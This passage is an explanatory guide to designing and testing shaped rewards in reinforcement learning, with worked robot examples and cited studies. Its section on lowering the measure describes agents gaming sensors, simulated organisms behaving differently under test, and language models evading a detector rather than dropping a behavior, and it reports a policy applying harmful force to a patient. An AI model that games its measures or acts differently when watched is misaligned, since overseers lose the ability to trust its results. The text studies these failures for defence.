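If every useful route crosses the slope, a heavy penalty can make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose the long route in the two-route example is closed, and the robot can stay at its base for a return of 0. With P = 10, the trip past the pit returns 13.22 on average. A direct penalty of c for each step from A or B lowers that average by 1.95c, so the robot stays at its base if c is above about 6.8. Without a slope, it would stay only if P were above about 146, and staying would then be right because the trip would have a negative average return under the true reward.

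In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested several safe learning methods on a slippery 20-by-20 grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and had to stay out of lava in at least 95% of episodes. Their method, RECREG, checks each action and hands control to a separately trained backup policy when the risk is too high. Another method, QL-λ, is Q-learning with a fixed multiple of the safety cost subtracted from the reward. The table gives averages over ten runs.

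| Method | Return | Share of episodes without lava |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.303 | 36.8% |
| QL-λ | 0.998 | 99.8% |
| RECREG | 0.998 | 99.8% |
| CPO | 0 | 98.2% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0 | 95.9% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0 | 93.9% |

The last three methods never reached the goal, although QL-λ and RECREG show that an agent could reach it with almost no risk. Goodall and Belardinelli do not explain these failures. The agents may have learned not to attempt the task, or they may never have found the goal and so learned only about the lava.

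In another task from the same paper, an agent had to keep a data buffer from running empty in at least 96% of episodes, and received a reward of −1 each time it filled the buffer quickly. A method that suppresses risky actions filled the buffer quickly on all 40 steps. Its buffer never ran empty, but its return was −40. RECREG also met the requirement, with a return of −21.7.

An agent that doesn't attempt the task commits few violations, and its return settles at exactly what an idle agent would earn. A designer can check for this problem before training by adding up the penalties along the best known route. If the total exceeds the reward for finishing, the penalty is too large or extends too far from the undesired states.

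### How policy-invariant shaping can still fail

Goodall and Belardinelli saw a potential difference make an agent refuse a worthwhile task, which in theory can't happen. They used a 15-by-15 grid with a more complicated safety rule. After entering certain cells, the agent apparently had to reach a different kind of cell and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. A program tracked which of the rule's 22 stages the agent was in. The paper describes the rule inconsistently, but the version given here fits that number of stages.

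Automated shaping and cycle-based shaping both added γv(next stage) − v(current stage) to the safety cost. Automated shaping calculated v so that it rose as the agent came closer to breaking the rule. Cycle-based shaping set v to the smallest number of steps that would return the program to its first stage.

QL-λ collapsed to the safest possible policy and earned no task reward with automated shaping, but became safer and better at the task with cycle-based shaping. RECREG's own learner was less sensitive to the choice of shaping. Automated shaping made its training slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy, while cycle-based shaping made training more stable and led to an optimal one.

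Goodall and Belardinelli take the collapse as evidence that methods like QL-λ are hard to tune, since small changes in the cost can upset the balance between safety and reward. But a fixed multiple of a potential difference is still a potential difference, so the balance at the optimum should not have changed. Either the learning process caused the collapse or a condition of the theorem did not hold, and the paper does not test which.

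Policy invariance does not limit how long learning takes. Suppose again that the two-route robot can only go past the pit or stay at its base for a return of 0. All its estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and P is 10. The first crossing makes its estimate for leaving the base negative, so from then on it leaves only when it explores. Even if it never falls, it needs 18 crossings before the estimate rises above zero. With a dip of 10 in the potential at A and B it needs 29, and with a dip of 100 it needs 50. If it explores on 1% of trips, that takes about 1,800, 2,900 and 5,000 trips respectively. If a designer stopped training after 2,000 trips, the robot with either dip would still stay at its base, although its optimal policy is to go.

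Several details of the RECREG experiments could also have broken the theorem's conditions. Episodes stop after 250 steps, and the published formula does not set v to zero at that point. Cycle-based shaping gives an infinite v to stages where the agent has already broken the rule, which the theorem does not allow. The discount factors also do not match. RECREG's backup policy does not discount costs before a violation, but the shaping formula contains γ, so it rewards the backup policy for staying close to a violation.

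When an agent does not do the task, a useful test is to start some episodes from states beyond the slope, or to keep training it with more exploration. If it then begins to do the task, the shaping had only slowed its learning. If it still does not, the designer should check the terminal potentials and discount factors, and then whether the original penalty was already too large.

### Detours into hazards without a slope

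A penalty slope around one hazard can push an agent into another that the designer forgot. Suppose the two-route robot also has a third route of 7 steps through a puddle. The puddle damages its motor, which should subtract 10 from the return, but the designer has left this out of the reward. With P = 10, the designer's reward gives a return of 13 for the third route and 13.22 for the short route, so the robot takes the short route. Adding a direct penalty above about 0.11 per step at A and B makes the robot go through the puddle instead, for a true return of 3.

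If an agent's route takes it through a puddle that damages it, the training curves look normal when the return does not include the damage. The designer can detect the problem from a change of route or from a rise in some harm that the reward does not measure, such as damage that needs repair. Once they know about the puddle, they can add a penalty for it, but this doesn't help with hazards that appear only after training.

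*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives an example of a missing penalty, using a robot in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer has seen only grass and dirt, so they reward the robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt to grass. When the robot enters a world with lava, it drives straight through the lava because the reward includes no penalty for it.

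They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment. For each possible true reward, the probability that the designer would write a particular reward is proportional to

e^(β × expected true return in the training environment)

where the return is that of an agent following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then works backwards from the written reward to the likely true ones. Because the training environment had no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava heavily explains the designer's choice just as well as one that ignores it.

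A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still enter it. Suppose a shortcut through one lava cell saves 3, and the true reward for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The shortcut gains 3 on average, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case, a loss of 7, goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. In their tests, this avoided lava even when the robot had only raw sensor features and no lava detector. It did substantially better than following the written reward literally.

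A risk-averse robot avoids new terrain even when it is harmless, so it may not attempt tasks that it could do safely. The method also relies on approximations, because the exact calculation requires finding the best behavior for every reward the designer might have written, which is intractable in most problems.

### Getting stuck between two slopes

A robot that follows a potential field can stop where opposing forces cancel. A learning agent can get stuck in a similar way between two penalized areas if its discount factor is low. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 20 for reaching a goal four steps away, and a slope adds a penalty of 2 to each of the first three steps. There are no other penalties for moving, except on a second slope behind the robot. With γ = 0.9, the return from crossing to the goal is 9.16. With γ = 0.5, it is −1, so the robot does better to stay where it is. If the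 designer expresses the slope penalty as a potential difference instead, crossing is better at any discount factor above zero.

Even when crossing is the better choice, the robot may not learn this. If it initially estimates that turning back is better at every step, and random exploration moves it forward on 5% of steps, it will make four forward moves in a row about once in 160,000 attempts.

A stuck agent moves back and forth in a small area while its success rate stays flat. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes an automatic check for this, which flags an improvement of less than 5% after more than 1,000 episodes. But the trial runs lasted only 500 episodes, so the check could never trigger. A flat curve can also have other causes, so it helps to watch what the agent does. If it is stuck, the designer can narrow the penalty's slopes to leave a clear path, raise the discount factor,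 or start some episodes nearer the goal.

This may also be why the groups of sixteen robots that Hosseini Semnani and colleagues trained got stuck so often, since each robot had moving penalty slopes on several sides.

### Too little exploration near the hazard

A slope that keeps an agent away from a hazard also prevents it from learning how dangerous the hazard is. Suppose the designer assumes that the two-route robot slips on 5% of its steps beside the pit, but the true figure is 0.5%. With P = 10, the short route returns 15.7 on average, and the long route returns 3.7 less. To rule out a slip rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the robot would need to take 59 steps in a row beside the pit without slipping, which is about 30 trips on the short route. If it takes that route on 1% of trips, it would need about 3,000 trips in all.

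Early accidents can have the same effect as a slope. In the game Pommerman, players try to blow each other up with bombs and often kill themselves. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) calculates that an agent that moves at random after placing a bomb has about a 0.4 probability of dying from it. In a narrow corridor with a powerful bomb, only one of the 5⁹ (nearly two million) possible sequences of nine actions is safe.

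An agent may have to place eight bombs just to reach its opponents, according to *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). If each bomb has a 40% chance of killing the agent, its chance of dying on the way is 98%. Even at 16%, the risk on an empty board, it is 75%. The only positive reward comes when all the opponents are dead, so nearly all of the agent's early experience with bombs is bad. The danger comes mostly from the random moves it makes after placing a bomb, but the agent may learn to avoid bombs and never practice escaping from them.

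Designers can recognise this failure when visits near the hazard, or uses of the dangerous action, fall almost to zero early in training and stay there. In a simulator, the designer can start episodes close to the hazard so the agent has to learn to get away. On real equipment, a harmless copy of the hazard may serve the same purpose, or a planner can rule out fatal actions while the agent explores.

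### Lowering the measure instead of the risk

A program can only penalize what it can measure, such as a sensor reading, and the agent may find a way to change the measurement without reducing the danger. Suppose P is only 10, and the designer tries to make the two-route robot take the long route by subtracting 1 for each step on which its sensor detects the pit. This lowers the return of the short route to 11.27, below the 12 of the long route. But if the robot can take one extra step to turn its sensor away, the short route returns 12.22. The robot then takes the short route with its sensor turned away, and still falls into the pit on 9.75% of trips. Raising the detection penalty to 100 doesn't change this, because the robot never incurs it.

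Evolutionary selection can have the same result. ChinAI retells how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. His program tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterwards. When Ofria varied the test's inputs to make it harder to recognize, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some still passed.

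Disagreement between measurements can reveal the problem. In one version of Lavaland, one sensor registered some cells as the target and another registered them as grass. A robot that took the written reward at face value went to those cells. The robot that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors registered as one, because it had no evidence about which sensor the designer would have trusted.

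A potential calculated from the sensor reading would give the robot no lasting reason to turn the sensor away, but it would not make the robot take the long route either. To get the robot to take that route, the designer needs either a larger penalty for the fall itself or a measurement that the robot can't influence, such as one from an overhead camera.

An agent can learn to avoid the penalty without avoiding accidents, in which case the measured penalty falls but an independent count of accidents does not. Similarly, penalizing a language model whenever a detector finds a behavior can reduce detections more than it reduces the behavior.

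## Testing a shaped reward before and after training

A designer can find many faults in a reward on paper before training. Other faults appear only in the training curves or when the designer changes the learning algorithm or the layout of the environment.

### Write the true reward separately

The first step is to write the true reward as a measure of outcomes and keep all shaping rewards in a separate function. Knox and colleagues found that researchers working on self-driving cars rarely do this. They collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and judged that 13 shaped their rewards. One reward penalized every lane change, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

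They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the papers' authors for missing details. Eight of the ten used shaping, but only two acknowledged it. None of the eight described the shaping separately from the true reward or used a recognized method for leaving the optimal policy unchanged.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest deciding what belongs in the true reward by listing the task's objectives and asking why each one matters. The reason to "avoid traffic", for example, is to "minimize time". A designer who starts with "stay away from the pit" would arrive at "avoid damage to the robot", and would then put damage in the true reward and distance from the pit in the shaping.

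Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* recommends measuring the true return without discounting in any task that ends, whatever discount factor the learning algorithm uses. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, discounting reduces a penalty 46 seconds away to about 1% of its size.

### Rank complete runs by hand

The designer then writes out a few complete runs, or trajectories, ranks them from best to worst, and checks that their returns are in the same order. Knox and colleagues took reward functions from ten papers and compared the returns of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. They could test only nine of the reward functions, because the tenth paper's task had no collisions. The car that crashed had the higher return under seven of the nine, although anyone would prefer the parked car.

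One of the seven rewards came with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and takes away 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks the car. On a 1 km route, driving and then crashing returns about 501, staying parked returns 0, and arriving returns 1,003. The collision penalty would have to be above 501 just to rank the crash below staying parked, and a longer route would need a larger penalty.

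The designer of the two-route robot might rank five cases as in the table below. The third case is the short route with its outcome still unknown, so its return is an average over the possible outcomes.

| From best to worst, by hand | P = 10 | P = 10, with a direct penalty of 3 | P = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely by the short route | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Takes the long route | 12 | 12 | 12 |
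| Sets out on the short route | 13.22 | 7.37 | 11.27 |
| Stays at its base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slips from A | −12 | −15 | −32 |

With P = 10, setting out on the short route has a higher expected return than taking the long route, so the robot takes the risk. The four cases with a certain outcome are in the right order, so the designer would miss the problem without testing the uncertain case. A direct penalty of 3 for each step from A or B corrects the order of setting out on the short route and taking the long one, but it ranks a safe crossing below the long route, even though the robot arrives sooner and unharmed. With P = 30, every pair is in the right order.

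With P = 10, a direct penalty of 1 would also rank all five correctly. The designer should therefore check the true reward alone as well as the total.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(C − D) / √((C + D + X)(C + D + Y))

C is the number of pairs whose order is the same in the person's ranking and in the returns, and D is the number whose order is opposite. X is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the table, the first two columns each have nine pairs right and one wrong, so both score 0.8, and the third scores 1. The robot takes the short route in the first column and the long route in the second despite their equal scores,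 so the designer should also check which pair is wrong.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged when all runs share the same starting conditions. This suggests a stricter test of the designer's program, which is to check that the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(start) for every complete run from the same start. If a run that ends in the pit gives a different total, the program has probably given the pit a nonzero potential.

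In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners picked reward functions that trained good policies 41% more often when they could see the score than when they saw only the reward functions. The task was a small grid world, so the result may not carry over to harder problems. Some automated systems use a similar check. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one called CARD, in which a language model writes the rewards. Before training an agent, CARD tests whether each new reward ranks earlier successes above earlier failures.

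A reward can pass on every run the designer thought of but fail on one that the agent discovers. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a poor policy, mainly because optimization takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data. A short list of handwritten runs can also miss situations that the agent reaches, so the designer should add any strange behavior seen in training to the list.

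### Calculate the indifference point

The next check is how much risk the reward makes worthwhile. If an agent can either act, with some risk of disaster, or safely stay put, the two have equal expected returns when the probability of disaster is

q = (G_success − G_idle) / (G_success − G_disaster)

where each G is the return of that outcome. Below this risk, acting has the higher expected return. Knox uses an example where success returns 10, idling 0 and a crash −50. The indifference point is then 10/60, so the reward favors driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, which is still better than staying parked.

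The designer can also choose the acceptable risk first and solve for the return of a disaster:

G_disaster = G_success − (G_success − G_idle)/q

At a rate of one crash in a thousand trips, a crash must return −9,990. At one in a million, it must return about −10 million, which is large enough to cause the learning problems Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described.

Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points, the crash risks at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns, for the two driving rewards that had ranked the crash below staying parked. One reward, for crossing an intersection, gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Success returned 0.8, idling −1 and a crash −10.1, so the reward favored driving up to a crash risk of 16.5%. Idling returned −1 because the step penalties continued until the time limit. The penalty was meant to save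 time, but applying it to idle steps more than doubled the indifference point, which would otherwise have been 7.3%.

The other reward was for driving among pedestrians, and its indifference point was 3.8%, or about one collision per kilometre. (The paper gives a crash return of −516, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which matches 3.8%.) Even this stricter reward would favor driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers roughly estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States do. The calculations assume typical speeds and routes and leave out discounting, but a gap this large is unlikely to depend on those details. One of the seven rewards that failed the first check was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

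When the agent has a safe way to do its task, the designer should use that as the comparison instead of idling. For the two-route robot, the long route returns 12, and the short route returns 16 if the robot doesn't fall. With P = 10, the short route has the higher expected return as long as the risk of a fall is below 14%. With P = 30, that limit drops to 8.2%. The actual risk is 9.75%, so the short route is better with P = 10 and the long route is better with P = 30.

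A designer who cannot name an acceptable risk can work it out from comparisons. Shi and Knox's method generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes for the designer to choose between, and each choice rules out about half of the remaining reward weights. Suppose the designer would choose the long route if the robot slipped on 5% of steps beside the pit, but the short route if it slipped on 0.5%. P must then be between about 22.5 and 380. Asking about a 1% slip rate splits this range at about 183. Shi and Knox prove that their method needs few questions, but they have not tested it with people, who may give inconsistent answers about small risks.

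The designer should also check whether the learning program changes the reward. Some programs clip every reward to a range such as −1 to 1. Knox warns about this with the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If idling returns 0, driving has a higher expected reward than idling only when the chance of a collision is below about one in a million. After clipping, driving has the higher expected reward whenever that chance is below one in two.

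One objection to a strict crash penalty is that a novice agent crashes often, so it would correctly learn not to drive at all and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The true reward stays the same throughout, and the temporary reduction in the penalty counts as shaping.

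### Watch three curves during training

During training, the designer should plot the true return, the shaped return and the number of times the agent enters an undesired state per trip. Knox recommends plotting the first two together. Only three of the eight driving papers that used shaping reported any return. Readers of the other five could not easily tell whether the cars crashed because they had learned badly or because crashing earned more reward.

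| Shaped return | True return | Entries per trip | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Fall | Training is working |
| Rises | Stays low or falls | Any | The agent is collecting shaping rewards instead of doing the task |
| Levels off | Levels off at the idle value | Fall to zero | The agent is avoiding the task |
| Rises | Rises | Stay high | The true reward penalizes entries too little |
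| Stays low | Rises | Fall | A direct penalty covers part of a good route |
| Rises, then drops | Rises, then drops | Fall, then rise again | The agent has forgotten the danger |

For example, with P = 10 and no slope, the two-route robot's true return levels off at about 13.2, but the robot keeps falling on nearly 10% of trips. The problem is visible only in the count of falls, because both return curves look normal.

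With a direct penalty, the gap between the two return curves measures how long the agent spends near the hazard. At a penalty of 1 per step, the gap averages 1.95 while the robot uses the short route and is zero once it switches to the long one. With a potential difference, the gap between the discounted returns should stay at −Φ(start), except in episodes that the program cuts off early without resetting the potential. The gap between undiscounted returns can grow even if the program is correct, because the shaping rewards cancel only after discounting.

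Random exploration can itself cause accidents, so the designer should take these measurements from separate test episodes where the agent does not explore. A small number of tests can miss rare accidents. After 300 trips without a fall, the risk per trip could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a risk of one in a thousand at the same confidence, the robot would need about 3,000 trips without a fall.

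### Remove the slope and retrain

After training, the designer can remove or fade out the slope and continue training on the true reward. With P = 10 and a direct penalty of 1, the two-route robot will eventually return to the short route, but with P = 30, it will stay on the long one. If the agent's behavior changes permanently, the slope was producing behavior that the true reward should produce on its own.

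Varying the slope's weight is a similar test. With P = 10, lowering the direct penalty from 1 to 0.5 makes the robot return to the pit, but with P = 30 the long route is optimal at any weight.

The designer should also test the reward with other learning algorithms. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied what happens when people adjust a reward until one agent performs well. In their grid world, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for every step on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

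The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. Across four algorithms, tested on 107 functions, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward that works well with one algorithm may therefore do badly with another, even if the reward and the algorithms are sound.

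Thirty people with experience or training in reinforcement learning then had an hour to design a reward for the same task. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts. Of those 22, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than their submitted one with some standard algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

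Most participants (83%) set the rewards by asking how good each situation was, without considering how rewards add up. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A handwritten run in which the agent only drinks would have exposed the problem before training. Designers can easily make the same mistake when they grade the cells around a pit by how dangerous they feel.

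Knox and colleagues consider trial and error acceptable in two cases. The first is when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, which is part of the solution and does not redefine the task. The second is when the agent's behavior shows the designer that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

### Test in altered environments

In the same study, 83% of the participants' rewards were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were when they were in opposite corners. The two-route robot's reward is just as sensitive to layout. With P = 30, adding one step to the long route lowers its return to 11, below the short route's 11.27, and the robot goes back to the pit. If the designer would accept a safe route of up to 15 steps to avoid the pit, P must be above about 94. Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, addresses the same weakness.

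An environment that looks easy can test a reward better than one that looks hard. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that searches for environments likely to expose a bad driving reward. With a simulated designer, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. One revealing environment was a road with only two other cars, where the reward made the autonomous car crash.

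The designer should also watch the agent, because it can score well and still behave harmfully. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested systems in which language models write and revise rewards. Nine of 67 trained policies for simulated humanoids earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

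Video alone may not reveal such problems. The raters' judgments of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 on the care tasks, where success depends partly on forces that a viewer cannot see. If excessive force is an undesired state, the designer needs to log the force itself.

### Whether to shape at all

Some researchers think designers should avoid shaping altogether. Knox endorses Sutton and Barto's rule that rewards should specify only outcomes, as do Russell and Norvig in their textbook on artificial intelligence.

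He and his colleagues mainly argue that a shaping reward differs from a true reward even when both encourage sensible behavior. If the weights are right, spending more fuel to avoid a collision is a worthwhile trade, but an agent that gives up real outcomes to collect a shaping reward gets a worse result. Shi and Knox add that shaping builds in people's beliefs about how to do a task, which may be wrong. Potential-based shaping answers the first objection, but Knox notes that it is still controversial and that users often overlook its assumptions.

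The usual reply is that an agent may never learn from a sparse true reward. In the key-and-door task described earlier, for example, agents almost never succeeded without shaping. Booth and colleagues also point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule by adding an exploration bonus to the reward in one of their algorithms.

Designers often shape rewards when they don't need to. In the study by Booth and colleagues, every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped it. For two of the four algorithms, the sparse reward was the best of the 107 reward functions tested. Trying the true reward alone first therefore makes sense, at least in a simulator. On a real machine, avoiding a few accidents may justify a shaped reward even if the agent could learn without it.

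| What the designer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The true reward ranks runs wrongly or makes too much risk worthwhile | Correct the true reward before adding any shaping |
| The agent learns from the true reward, and accidents in training are cheap | Leave out the shaping |
| The true reward is right, but learning is too slow or costs too many accidents | Add a potential difference |
| The true reward is right, and some good policy never needs to enter the region near the hazard | A direct penalty there is also safe |
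| Behavior changes for good when the slope is removed | Raise the terminal penalty, or add the missing cost to the true reward |
| Results change with the learning algorithm | Keep the true reward and retune only the shaping |
| Behavior is wrong in a new layout | Rank runs by hand in that layout and correct the true reward |
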